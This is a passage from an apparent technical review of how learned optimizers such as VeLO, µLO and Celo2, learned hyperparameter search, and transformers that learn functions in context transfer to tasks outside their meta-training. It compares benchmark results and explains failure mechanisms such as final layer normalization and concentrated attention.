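The benchmark, VeLOdrome, has 83 tasks, each of which one chip can finish in under an hour. These hand-designed tasks are meant to be more typical than the randomly generated training tasks, but they come from the same families of networks, so they belong at steps 1 and 2 of the transfer-distance scale (new instances and wider parameter ranges). Metz and colleagues ran VeLO once on each task for 10,000 training steps, then measured how many steps Adam needed to reach the same loss with the best of about 15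 learning rates.

VeLO was faster than Adam on every task. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on over 14%. It also beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam with more adjustable settings, on over 85% of the tasks. NAdamW was a much stronger baseline, using the best of 1,000 combinations of settings tried on each task.

The comparison with Adam somewhat favors VeLO because Adam's learning rate stayed constant throughout each run, while VeLO could shrink its steps toward the end. On an extended set of 109 tasks, VeLO's median speedup fell from 3.25 to 2.18 when the baselines included Adam with a decaying learning rate. VeLO also failed badly on some of these tasks. At the fifth percentile, it needed 10,000 steps to reach a loss that tuned Adam reached in about 300.

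A harder test used six larger problems from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. The team gave Adam a warm-up and a decaying learning rate, and tried 20 random settings per problem. VeLO matched or beat the best of them on training loss in five of the six problems. These five included two speech recognition problems, although meta-training had included no speech, and one German-to-English translation problem. On the sixth, which used a graph network to process linked objects such as the atoms in a molecule, VeLO did about as well as the median Adam setting. In a further test with 100 settings instead of 20, Adam overtook VeLO on translation.

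VeLO also succeeded on several kinds of problem that were missing from meta-training. It did about as well as the 1,000-trial search on two neural radiance field (NeRF) tasks, in which a network learns a three-dimensional scene from photographs. It did as well or better on two MLP-Mixers, which are image classifiers with an architecture not used in meta-training. It also reached a lower training loss than the usual optimizer on object detection, where a network draws boxes around the things in a picture. When VeLO trained a 200-million-weight transformer to imitate play on 46 Atari games, it roughly equaled an Adam setup that other researchers had tuned for that task.

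MLP-Mixer is a step 3 test (a new family with the same inputs and outputs), and NeRF, object detection and speech recognition are step 4 tests. Most in-context learners have no comparable results on problems this far from their training tasks, but they also have to learn without a gradient.

### Where VeLO failed

Metz and colleagues counted any result worse than a tuned baseline as a failure, which is a demanding standard for VeLO because it is used without tuning.

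VeLO's most important failure was on large models. It kept up with Adam on vision transformers of ordinary size but lagged on the largest, ViT-H/14, which has 650 million weights. Researchers had refined the Adam settings for that comparison for over a year. On a language model with eight billion weights, however, VeLO was unstable and did worse after the same number of steps than even an untuned hand-designed optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step. Across several kinds of network, VeLO lagged once models passed roughly 500 million weights. Even at 100 million weights, many language-model runs diverged until the VeLO team added a small penalty on large weights.

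VeLO also got worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps. On a graph network that predicted the energies of crystals, it did better in 46,000 steps than tuned Adam did in 184,000. But in runs of 200,000 steps or more, its final loss was worse than in its own shorter runs. This limit came from meta-training. An earlier version, meta-trained on runs of at most 20,000 steps, was already unstable on some longer ones, and further meta-training on long runs removed the instability. Combining the gradients from ten steps into one update also fixed the problem, without changing the learned rule. VeLO then made a tenth as many updates, which brought its inputs back into the range covered in meta-training.

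People often continue training a network after a first run, for example to adapt it to new data. VeLO handled this badly, having been trained only on runs that started from random weights. On 620 tasks, the team stopped VeLO partway, continued training in four different ways, and compared the results with a single uninterrupted run. Continuing past the number of steps VeLO had originally been given was the worst choice in 52% of cases. Restarting VeLO from scratch on the partly trained network often made the loss jump, and the same happened when Adam had done the earlier training. Keeping VeLO's internal state and giving it a new, longer total number of steps worked best of the four.

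The team tested VeLO on reinforcement learning with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving in one direction. When PPO, a standard algorithm, supplied the gradients, the robot learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than with default Adam. With gradients from evolution strategies, it learned only to stand still. These gradients are noisy, and VeLO also struggled with them on other tasks in the extended benchmark, even though 8% of its meta-training tasks had used them. The noisy gradients may therefore explain the failure as much as reinforcement learning does. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that its optimizer clearly outperforms VeLO on reinforcement learning tasks.

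Finally, the team used VeLO to meta-train a new optimizer with the same architecture, which would have been a step toward optimizers that improve themselves. Training diverged after about 500 steps. VeLO did make continual progress when meta-training an older, simpler learned optimizer.

| Test | What was new | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLOdrome | Details of familiar kinds of network | 1–2 | Faster than tuned Adam on all 83 tasks |
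| ViT-H/14, eight-billion-weight language model | Size | 2 | Worse than the baselines |
| Runs beyond 200,000 steps | Length | 2 | Worse than the baselines, sometimes worse than shorter runs |
| Continued training | Starting weights | 2 | Loss often jumps or drifts upward |
| MLP-Mixer | Architecture | 3 | Level with a 1,000-trial search, or better |
| Meta-training VeLO's own architecture | Architecture | 3 | Diverges |
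| NeRF, object detection | Kind of problem | 4 | Level with or better than the baselines |
| Ant | Kind of problem, source of gradients | 4 | Walks poorly or stands still |

The steps of the scale don't predict these results very well. VeLO succeeded on some step 4 tests and failed on several at step 2. This can happen because a new kind of problem may still give VeLO familiar inputs, such as gradients, losses and the clock, while a very large network or a very long run can make those inputs unfamiliar. A better measure of distance for VeLO would probably be based on those inputs.

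### The independent test

A year later, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), mostly from the University of Edinburgh, tested VeLO on four MLCommons problems and reached a much less favorable conclusion. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* compared it with five hand-designed optimizers, each with the same default settings on every problem. Three were versions of Adam with a warm-up and a decaying learning rate. The other two, heavy ball and Nesterov, were forms of gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

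Rezk and colleagues first tested the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. They gave it a fixed amount of computing time and set its planned number of steps to either the number that would fit into that time or 75% of that number. On Criteo, where a network predicts clicks on advertisements, VeLO reached the target for training performance only with the shorter setting. On OGBG, where a graph network predicts properties of molecules, it reached the target only with the longer one. The planned number of steps therefore matters and may need tuning. However, Adam with a decaying learning rate also needs this number, so VeLO adds no extra burden compared with their baselines.

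They also compared losses after a fixed number of steps, averaged over three runs. A lower loss is better, and validation loss is measured on data held back from training.

| Problem | VeLO, training | Best baseline, training | VeLO, validation | Best baseline, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo (clicks) | 0.1229 | 0.1220 (NAdamW) | 0.1240 | 0.1237 (Adam, NAdamW) |
| FastMRI (medical scans) | 0.2804 | 0.2692 (NAdam) | 0.2851 | 0.2850 (Adam) |
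| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.1046 | 0.0470 (Adam, NAdamW) | 1.5017 | 1.6345 (NAdamW) |
| OGBG (molecules) | 0.0153 | 0.0165 (Adam) | 0.0522 | 0.0462 (Nesterov) |

VeLO had the lowest loss in two of the eight comparisons, training on OGBG and validation on ImageNet. In three others it was within 1% of the lowest loss, and on FastMRI validation the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. It also had a lower training loss than both momentum methods on all four problems. No baseline had the lowest loss in all eight comparisons either. The table therefore shows that VeLO is not reliably better than ordinary optimizers, but it does not show that VeLO is a bad optimizer.

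VeLO compared worst with Adam on ImageNet, where its training loss was more than twice as high. It also did better than the other optimizers on validation there, and the two results are probably connected. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the other optimizers overfitted the training photographs, and that VeLO did better on new photographs because it fitted the training ones less closely. However, a baseline with tuned settings did better than VeLO on validation, reaching a loss of 1.12 and classifying 77.4% of new photographs correctly, against 72.9% for VeLO.

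On OGBG the pattern is reversed, and VeLO has the best training loss and the worst validation loss of the six optimizers. But the validation loss is misleading here, because VeLO scored higher than Nesterov on new molecules (27.6 against 23.0) by average precision, the benchmark's own measure for this problem.

Rezk and colleagues measured speed by how long each optimizer took to reach a target, and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1. On training targets, Adam scored a perfect 1.00, while VeLO scored 0.19 by time and 0.00 by number of steps. The 0.00 overstates how badly VeLO did, because it reached two of the four targets in about one and a half times as many steps as Adam. On validation targets, VeLO had the best score by time, at 0.71, or 0.74 when it was given a shorter run length in advance, compared with 0.49 for the best baseline.

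### Why the two evaluations disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines. The original team measured its largest speedups against Adam with a constant learning rate, while Rezk and colleagues gave Adam a decaying one. In a check by the original team, the median speedup fell by a third, which also suggests that the choice of baseline matters.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the original MLCommons comparison already included a decaying learning rate and 20 trials per problem. What the baselines were tuned for probably matters too. According to Rezk and colleagues, the settings in that search were meant to give good validation results, whereas Metz and colleagues mainly reported training loss. A baseline tuned for validation can be easier to beat on training loss than an untuned one. In the ImageNet test, the tuned baseline that did so well on new photographs had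 a training loss of 0.55, more than ten times that of Adam with default settings.

The two evaluations also share only two problems, ImageNet with the same kind of residual network and OGBG, and their results disagree on both. On ImageNet, Metz and colleagues found that VeLO matched the best Adam trial on training loss and did substantially worse on validation, while Rezk and colleagues found the opposite. On OGBG, VeLO was mediocre on training loss in the first evaluation and best in the second. The baselines' settings evidently affect the ranking about as much as the choice of optimizer does. The ImageNet test also ran for 150,000 steps, close to the length at which VeLO weakens, which may have hurt its performance.

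VeLO did better in later tests by other groups when they stayed within its limits. Janson and colleagues used it to train the 86-million-weight image classifier for 150,000 steps and got about 78.4% accuracy, against 77.2% for tuned Adam with a decaying learning rate. On a language model with 355 million weights, VeLO's final loss was 2.89, against 2.91 for Adam. These gains are small, but the baseline was reasonable.

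*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) has the most recent comparison, which tests VeLO against the paper's own optimizer and Adam on 12 small tasks, nine of them with graph networks. On average, VeLO did 4.5% better than Adam with default settings, while Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task did 2.9% better than default Adam. VeLO beat default Adam on all nine graph networks, a type of network absent from its meta-training, but did worse on a small language model that fills in missing words. None of the Adam baselines had a decaying learning rate, so this comparison favors VeLO in the same way as the original one did.

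## Do smaller, more structured optimizers transfer better?

VeLO had to learn both the direction and the size of each weight update. Its worst failures came with very large models and very long runs, where the right update size can differ greatly from the one that worked in meta-training. Several groups have since built much smaller optimizers that let a formula or the user set some or all of the update size. These need between one and 100 GPU-hours of meta-training instead of thousands of TPU-months, and at least one works at model sizes where VeLO falls behind.

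### A formula for width

In a wider layer, each unit adds up more inputs. If every weight still moves by the same amount, the unit's total changes more at each step, and training can blow up. Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed a set of scaling rules in 2021, the maximal update parametrization or µP, that prevents this. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *µLO*, derived the version for learned optimizers. In hidden layers, the update becomes

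$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{1}{n}\,\lambda_1 d\,e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer, $d$ and $m$ are the direction and magnitude that the learned optimizer puts out for this weight, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are small constants. If a layer gets eight times as wide, each update shrinks to an eighth. The rules also set the size of the initial weights and scale the output layer.

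Thérien and colleagues tested the formula by meta-training the same optimizer architecture with and without it, using the same compute and the same simple image classifiers, which were 128, 512 or 1,024 units wide. The optimizer diverged on networks wider than 2,048 units without the formula, but training was still smooth at 8,192 with it. The formula also helped on networks with 16 layers instead of three and on runs 25 times as long as those in meta-training, although the theory behind it covers only width.

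On the widest networks in five groups of tasks, the two learned optimizers with the formula had average ranks of 1.6 and 2.0 among six optimizers, judged by training loss after 5,000 steps. AdamW, a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step, averaged 3.8. Thérien and colleagues chose its settings for each task from more than 500 options, but they did so at a width of 1,024 and didn't search again at larger widths. Adam with its own version of the width formula is a fairer baseline, and it averaged 2.6. Much of the advantage over AdamW therefore comes from the formula, which works for hand-designed optimizers too.

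### Learning the step size separately

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, still used a learned step size but trained it separately. In their optimizer, Celo, a small network computes an update for each weight, and a recurrent network, the scheduler, multiplies all the updates by a single number. They first meta-trained the update rule, then froze it and meta-trained the scheduler. Each meta-training task was to train a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 units on one of four image datasets, shrunk to 8×8 pixels. As in VeLO's meta-training, they randomly rescaled the classifier's weights to make the tasks more varied. Meta-training took 24 GPU-hours in total.

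The Celo paper tests its optimizer on 17 tasks from VeLO's benchmark in runs of 2,000 steps. The score is Adam's final loss divided by Celo's, averaged across results after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. For each task, Adam uses the best of about 15 constant learning rates. The paper also swaps out parts of Celo to measure what each contributes.

| Update rule | Step size | Score |
|---|---|---|
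| Adam | Best constant rate for each task | 1.00 |
| Learned | No scheduler | 0.99 |
| Adam | Learned scheduler | 1.06 |
| Learned | Learned scheduler | 1.20 |
| Learned | Learned scheduler, both meta-trained together | 0.89 |

Untuned, the learned rule alone roughly matches Adam with a tuned learning rate. The combination performs better than either part would suggest, but only if the two parts are trained one after the other. When Moudgil and colleagues trained them together, the optimizer quickly overfitted to the four meta-training tasks.

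These runs were no longer than the longest ones in meta-training. Celo's successor, *Celo2*, reports that Celo fails on large-scale tasks and attributes this to the learned scheduler.

### Celo2 learns only the direction

Celo2 has no scheduler. For each weight, a network with two hidden layers of eight units receives the weight, its gradient, and several running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. It puts out a single number. These numbers form a matrix $\Delta_t$ for each weight matrix $p_t$, and the update is

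$$p_{t+1}=p_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{O(\Delta_t)}{\lVert O(\Delta_t)\rVert_{\text{rms}}}+\alpha\,p_t\right)$$

The user chooses the step size $\eta_t$, its schedule, and the weight decay $\alpha$, which pulls weights toward zero. The denominator is the root mean square of the matrix entries. Dividing by it gives every update the same overall size before the step size is applied, so multiplying all the network's outputs by 100 would not change the update.

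The function $O$ orthogonalizes the matrix, which means that it evens out the strength of the update in different directions. Celo2 borrows this step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. After scaling the matrix down, it repeats the following calculation five times:

$$X\leftarrow 3.4445\,X-4.7750\,(XX^\top)X+2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

This changes each of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, from $s$ to $3.4445s-4.7750s^3+2.0315s^5$. A singular value of 0.01 grows to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40 and 1.09, then falls to 0.70. A singular value of 1 also ends at about 0.70, so the hundredfold difference between them disappears.

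Meta-training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours on the same four 8×8 image tasks, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The paper then compares Celo2 with AdamW and VeLO on much larger problems. As usual, VeLO was not tuned.

| Test | Tuning for Celo2 | Tuning for AdamW | Result for Celo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 XL, a language model with 1.3 billion weights | Seven step sizes, three weight decays | Settings from earlier, larger searches, plus further weight decays | Better than AdamW and VeLO |
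| Vision transformer, 50,000 steps on ImageNet | Seven step sizes | Seven step sizes | Better than AdamW; reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps |
| Three Atari games with PPO | Seven step sizes | Seven step sizes, in a range suggested by earlier work | Level with AdamW, far above VeLO |

This is impressive transfer for an optimizer that had only trained tiny image classifiers. The language model and the games are step 4 tests under the convention for optimizers, and the vision run was 25 times as long as any run in meta-training. However, the comparison with VeLO favors Celo2, because Celo2's result is the best of at least seven runs and VeLO had only one.

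Tuning mattered because Celo2's best step size fell 23-fold as the language models grew, from 0.000464 at 30 million weights to 0.0002 at 124 million and 0.00002 for GPT-3 XL. An optimizer that learned its step size on small networks would have had to reproduce that drop. AdamW's chosen learning rate fell even more, by a factor of about 100. In this respect Celo2 is about as general as AdamW, whose users also have to find a new learning rate for each kind of model.

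### Why did Celo2 do badly in another test?

Choi and colleagues tested Celo2 on their 12 small tasks and found it worse than Adam with default settings. They were presenting an optimizer of their own, which restricts the learned part in another way. It stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time: the latest gradient, the two before it, the four before those, and so on, so that six averages cover 63 steps. A network with 37,389 weights then decides how to mix them. For a group of up to 256 weights, the update is

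$$\Delta\theta=-s\sum_h a_h S_h$$

where the $S_h$ are the stored averages, the coefficients $a_h$ are non-negative and add up to one, and the scale $s$ lies between 0 and 2. The optimizer can therefore only move along a mixture of gradients it has already seen. Choi and colleagues meta-trained it for 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with at most 8,450 weights, in runs of 160 steps.

| | Choi and colleagues' optimizer | VeLO | µLO | Celo2 | Default Adam |
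|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain over default Adam, 12 tasks | +5.32% | +4.46% | +0.38% | −6.01% | – |
| BERT-Tiny, loss | 3.462 | 3.846 | 3.808 | 5.162 | 3.781 |
| GPT-Tiny, loss | 4.280 | 4.229 | 4.543 | 4.540 | 4.285 |
| Vision transformer, accuracy | 31.2% | 35.2% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 25.4% |
| Nine graph networks, mean accuracy | 76.4% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 74.5% | 73.8% |

Celo2's poor average comes from the two language models and the vision transformer. On the graph networks it did slightly better than default Adam.

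These results most likely conflict with Celo2's own because Choi and colleagues did not tune its step size. On the vision transformer and the graph networks, they ran it at a constant 0.001 without weight decay. That was the highest value the Celo2 team tried, and the team had found it too high in its language and Atari tests. On the Celo2 team's vision transformer, the best value was about 22 times smaller, and the team combined it with a warm-up, a decay schedule and weight decay. For the two language models, Choi and colleagues copied the recipe for the model with 30 million weights, including its schedule.

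Model size may also matter. The language and vision models in this test had between four and seven million weights. Celo2's best step size rises as language models shrink, so the copied value may have been too low for these models. Only a search over step sizes on these tasks would show how much of the gap tuning would close.

A retest with tuned step sizes supports this explanation. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, tried seven step sizes and several weight decays for both Celo2 and AdamW, and adjusted how strongly they altered the training images. On a full-size vision transformer, Celo2 reached 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 74.0% for AdamW. On a residual network, both reached 75.8%. The retest is not fully independent, because Eugene Belilovsky is an author of both papers.

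The comparison by Choi and colleagues is still useful to someone who wants an optimizer that works without tuning. VeLO and their own optimizer did fairly well untuned, but Celo2 did not. Their average slightly overstates their optimizer's performance, because in its language-model runs Adam trained the embeddings and output layer. When their optimizer trained all the weights, its loss rose to 3.755 on BERT-Tiny and 4.330 on GPT-Tiny, and the GPT-Tiny loss is worse than default Adam's.

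They also report that their optimizer carries over to BERT-Base, with 109.5 million weights, where it tied with Adam at a loss of 7.410. This is weak evidence, because two optimizers will also tie if both make little progress. BERT-Tiny, one twenty-fifth the size, reached losses between 3.4 and 3.8 on the same kind of task, so BERT-Base had evidently learned very little with either optimizer.

### How much of the generality was learned?

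One way to test this is to keep an optimizer's hand-designed parts and replace only the learned one. The Celo2 paper came close to this when it compared Celo2 with Muon on the language model with 124 million weights. Both optimizers used the same orthogonalization, normalization and scaling, and Adam for the remaining weights. Their update rules differed only in that Muon orthogonalizes a running average of the gradient, while Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of its learned network. After tuning, the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final difference was tiny, and Celo2 without the matching scale factor finished behind Muon, with a loss of 3.3679.

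In this test, the learned network did about as well as a running average, a method people have used for decades. Huang and colleagues found that Muon had the lowest loss of the optimizers they compared on the model with 1.3 billion weights. They didn't test Muon on images, so orthogonalization could also explain some of Celo2's lead over AdamW there.

The learned part does matter. When the Celo2 team left out the random rescaling of weights during meta-training, the loss on their 30-million-weight language model rose from 3.81 to 4.42, even after they retuned the step size. The hand-designed parts evidently can't make up for a badly trained rule. Choi and colleagues ran a similar check by fixing the scale $s$ at 1 and giving all the stored averages equal weight. All three runs on the vision transformer then diverged, while all three with learned coefficients finished. Equal weighting is a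 weak baseline, however, because it counts very old gradients as much as new ones. On the nine graph networks, ordinary gradient descent with momentum and a tuned learning rate averaged 76.2%, almost the same as their optimizer's 76.4%, so the benefit of their optimizer there was mainly that it avoided the tuning.

Leaving the step size to the user isn't enough by itself either. Huang and colleagues also tuned the step size of an older learned optimizer, small_fc, which has neither orthogonalization nor normalized outputs, and it reached only 32.1% accuracy on the vision transformer. They then changed its meta-training so that it first imitated AdamW and only gradually switched to lowering the loss, and they let many training runs resume from a late point instead of restarting. With the same architecture, accuracy rose to 75.2%. Imitation accounts for a large part of the improvement in their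 language-model tests, so here too some of the optimizer's generality comes from a hand-designed one. Even after these changes, they found that their learned optimizers transferred less well between model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

Smaller, more structured optimizers transfer better than VeLO to large models, but largely because less has to transfer. Meta-training on tiny images can produce a rule for combining gradients that also works on language models and games. None of these experiments shows a learned rule that picks good step sizes for everything from tiny classifiers to models with a billion weights. With Celo2, a person searches for the step size by trying several values and comparing the results.

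### Learning to search without gradients

Hyperparameter optimization, the search for a good learning rate, network depth and other settings, can also be learned. The search can use the measured performance of each combination of settings, but it has no gradient to follow. OptFormer, an early large-scale attempt from 2022, is a transformer trained on records of earlier searches, many of them from a private Google dataset.

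Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) assembled a public equivalent in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*. They ran six search methods, including random search, on 3,095 tasks and recorded 557,100 searches of 100 trials each. Each record is a text that names the method, lists the settings with their allowed ranges, and gives every combination tried and its result. Transformers with 2 to 80 million weights learned to continue these texts. Given the name of a method and a new search space, the model proposes combinations as that method would. Klein and colleagues left out the task names, which OptFormer's training data included, so that the model couldn't rely on recognizing the tasks.

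The training data excluded seven search spaces. On the withheld space from TabRepo, a collection of results on tabular data, the largest model's searches often did about as well as the original methods. This is a moderate test, because the training data included seven other spaces from the same collection. The model matched the original methods less well on five withheld synthetic functions, whose values vary more sharply. A harder test was tuning a network that forecasts time series, a task from a benchmark family missing from training. The model followed the original methods less closely there but ended with similar results.

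A model could get good final results on an easy task even if it imitated the original method poorly, so Klein and colleagues also compared individual proposals. They gave the model and an original method the same 40 past trials and drew 500 proposals from each. For two methods that use past results to choose the next trial, the model's proposals grew more like the original's as training progressed. This is better evidence than final results that the model carries out something like the original procedure on new tasks.

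However, people designed the procedure. The training objective rewards the model for predicting what an existing method would try next, whether or not that is the best choice. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the model to the performance of the methods it imitates. To do better, the model would need further training that rewards good search results.

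## What happens when in-context learners meet unfamiliar functions?

Unlike learned optimizers, in-context learners of functions receive no gradient, so how they use their examples is determined by meta-training. Researchers have mostly studied these learners on small synthetic problems, where they know exactly which functions the model was trained on and can compare its performance with that of the best possible method.

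In-context learning also has practical uses in tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which predict the missing labels in a table from its labeled rows. As late as July 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* described these models' robustness to distribution shifts as underexplored.

### One transformer for each class of functions

Most of the synthetic studies follow the recipe that Garg and colleagues used for linear functions. A hidden function is drawn at random from any class the researchers choose, and a transformer predicts each output from its input and the earlier input-output pairs. The transformer has 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, which start out random, and it never sees any text. To speed up training, Garg and colleagues started with sequences of 11 pairs in which only five of the 20 input numbers could be nonzero.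 Every 2,000 steps, they let one more number vary and added two more pairs.

Besides the model for linear functions, a separate transformer was trained on each of three harder classes. A model that always answered 0 would have an error of 1 in the table.

| Class of functions | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 of 20 weights non-zero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
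| Two-layer networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (the same kind of network, trained on the examples) |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |

Lasso is a form of least squares that favors weights of exactly zero, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees. The comparison on decision trees is a little unfair to XGBoost, which is a general method, because the transformer had trained on a huge number of trees of this kind. These trees also depend only on whether each input number is positive, and XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs. Still, nobody had given the transformer a tree-learning algorithm, and the one it learned worked better on these trees than the standard methods.

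### Shifted and rescaled inputs

All the results in the table are for new instances, step 1 of the transfer-distance scale. Garg and colleagues also tested their linear model on sequences unlike those in training, and it coped well with several changes. When all the inputs came from a random 10-dimensional subspace, its error after 20 examples was 0.0014. In another test, each number in the input had the same sign in every example, but the query (the input whose output the model has to predict) did not follow this pattern. The error after 40 examples was 0.004, compared with 0.0006 on ordinary sequences. A model that copied the outputs of the most similar examples would have done much worse. When the outputs were noisy, the model's error rose at around 20 examples, as the error of least squares is known to do.

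Changes of scale were harder for the model. Tripling the weights of the hidden function raised the error after 40 examples to 0.028. Tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, and shrinking them to a third raised it to 0.30. Least squares has no error in any of these cases. Garg and colleagues concluded that the model had learned linear regression with some generality, and that fairly describes most of their results. But except in the scaling tests, they kept the average squared length of the inputs the same as in training, so most tests didn't take the model outside its usual range of sizes.

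Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, tested transformers further outside that range. They trained the transformers on inputs of ten numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centered on 0, and moved the center to 2 or 4 for the test, so the test inputs were typically about 2.2 or 4.1 times as far from zero as the training inputs. The transformers got gradually worse under the smaller shift and no longer learned from the examples under the larger one.

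In Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's experiments, a network's rank on familiar inputs did not predict its rank on shifted ones. Their theory helps explain how this can happen. They show that, for noise-free linear functions with normally distributed weights, the predictor with the lowest possible training loss is least squares, but only on sequences that the training distribution produces. Inputs centered on 4 could in principle appear in training, but so rarely that they have almost no effect on the loss.

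*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) found a similar limit with sine waves. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of a billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model did well on fairly rare frequencies, but its predictions failed at the extremes.

### Steeper lines

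Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, studied such failures in the most detail. They distinguish two abilities. A model has *in-distribution* in-context learning if its error stays below a small tolerance whenever the function, the examples and the query come from the training distribution and the examples determine the function. It has *distribution-independent* in-context learning if its error stays below the tolerance for every function in the class, every query, and every set of examples that determines the function. Least squares has the distribution-independent ability for linear functions.

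Naim and colleagues trained transformers the same size as Garg's on polynomials in one variable, with one model for each degree from 1 to 6. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line $a+bx$, and without noise any two points determine it. In training, they drew the inputs and coefficients uniformly from between −1 and 1. In testing, they widened only the range of the coefficients. The results for straight lines were as follows.

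| Coefficient range, relative to training | 1× | 2× | 3× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, mean squared error | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| The same error as a fraction of the outputs' mean square | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Ridge regression, mean squared error | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0023 |
| Least squares, mean squared error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

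Ridge regression, used here in a version for polynomials, is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. The raw errors overstate the transformer's failure because steeper lines have larger outputs. At ten times the training range, always predicting 0 would give a mean squared error of about 44, so the transformer still learns something from the examples. But even after correcting for output size, its error grows about a thousandfold when the range doubles. The models for higher degrees failed in almost the same way, with errors between 29 and 38 at ten times the range.

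A model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 also failed abruptly on inputs between −1 and 0. These are no larger in size, so the failures aren't caused only by large numbers. Naim and colleagues take these results as evidence against the common view that transformers carry out least squares or gradient descent internally.

### Final normalization limits the output

Naim and colleagues trace the failure to two features of the transformer, and one of them leads to a short proof. Just before the final readout, a standard transformer normalizes its hidden vector $h$, a list of $d$ numbers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

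$$\mathrm{LN}(h)=\gamma\odot\tilde h+\beta,\qquad \tilde h=\frac{h-\mu\mathbf 1}{\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned lists of $d$ numbers, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive constant that prevents division by zero. The squared deviations from the mean add up to $d s^2$, so

$$\lVert\tilde h\rVert^2=\frac{d\,s^2}{s^2+\varepsilon}\le d,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \lVert\mathrm{LN}(h)\rVert\le \max_i|\gamma_i|\,\sqrt d+\lVert\beta\rVert$$

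If the readout multiplies this vector by fixed weights $v$ and adds a constant $c$, the prediction can never exceed

$$B=\lVert v\rVert\left(\max_i|\gamma_i|\,\sqrt d+\lVert\beta\rVert\right)+|c|$$

in size. Nothing in $B$ depends on the examples or the query. Every polynomial except a constant eventually exceeds any fixed bound, so no transformer of this kind can have distribution-independent in-context learning for polynomials over all inputs. Only the last normalization has this effect. The earlier ones act inside layers that add their results to a running total, and that total can grow without limit.

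In practice, predictions level off at fixed values as the query moves away from the training range, whatever the true function is. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) had already observed this for linear functions in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* and named the limits "boundary values."

The proof establishes that there is a ceiling without giving its height, but the ceiling is not the main problem. When Naim and colleagues trained a new model without the final normalization, its error was no better than before, at 0.63 for three times the coefficient range and 36 for ten times. Deleting the normalization from the finished model was much worse, with an error of 434 even at the training scale, because the readout had only received normalized vectors.

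Another test supports the same conclusion. Multiplying all the example outputs by 5 multiplies the least-squares prediction by 5, but the transformers' predictions grew more slowly than the example outputs, with or without final normalization. So the transformers had not learned a correct regression rule whose predictions were limited only by final normalization.

### Attention on a few examples

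The other feature is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer brings information from the examples to the query. Each attention head gives position $j$ a score $z_j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_r e^{z_r}}$$

If the highest score exceeds all the others by at least $\Delta$, every other position gets at most $e^{-\Delta}$ times the top weight. With a gap of 5, that is less than 1% of the top weight. The quantity $1/\sum_j a_j^2$ measures how many positions the head effectively uses. It equals the number of positions when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single position has all the weight.

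Naim and colleagues kept the examples within the training range and drew the query from increasingly wide ranges. At nine times the training range, attention heads in the first layer effectively used only about 1.8 positions on average. They also prove that, in a simplified attention layer without normalization, the output for a very large query $x$ approaches $x\,a+b$, where $a$ depends on the layer's weights and the number of examples but not on the examples' values. In regression, those values should determine how fast the output grows with $x$.

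The evidence that this concentration occurs is stronger than the evidence that it causes the failure. The measurements used distant queries, but the errors for steeper lines arose with queries in the usual range. Evening out the attention weights did not help, either in the finished model or throughout training. Models with five other forms of attention had errors between 28 and 38 at ten times the coefficient range. One of the five was linear attention, which does not use exponentials.

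A network with neither attention nor final normalization, which just averages an encoding of each example, did even worse, with an error of 42, so the failure isn't limited to transformers. Final normalization and attention explain some of the ways these models fail, but removing them doesn't lead to a more general learned procedure.

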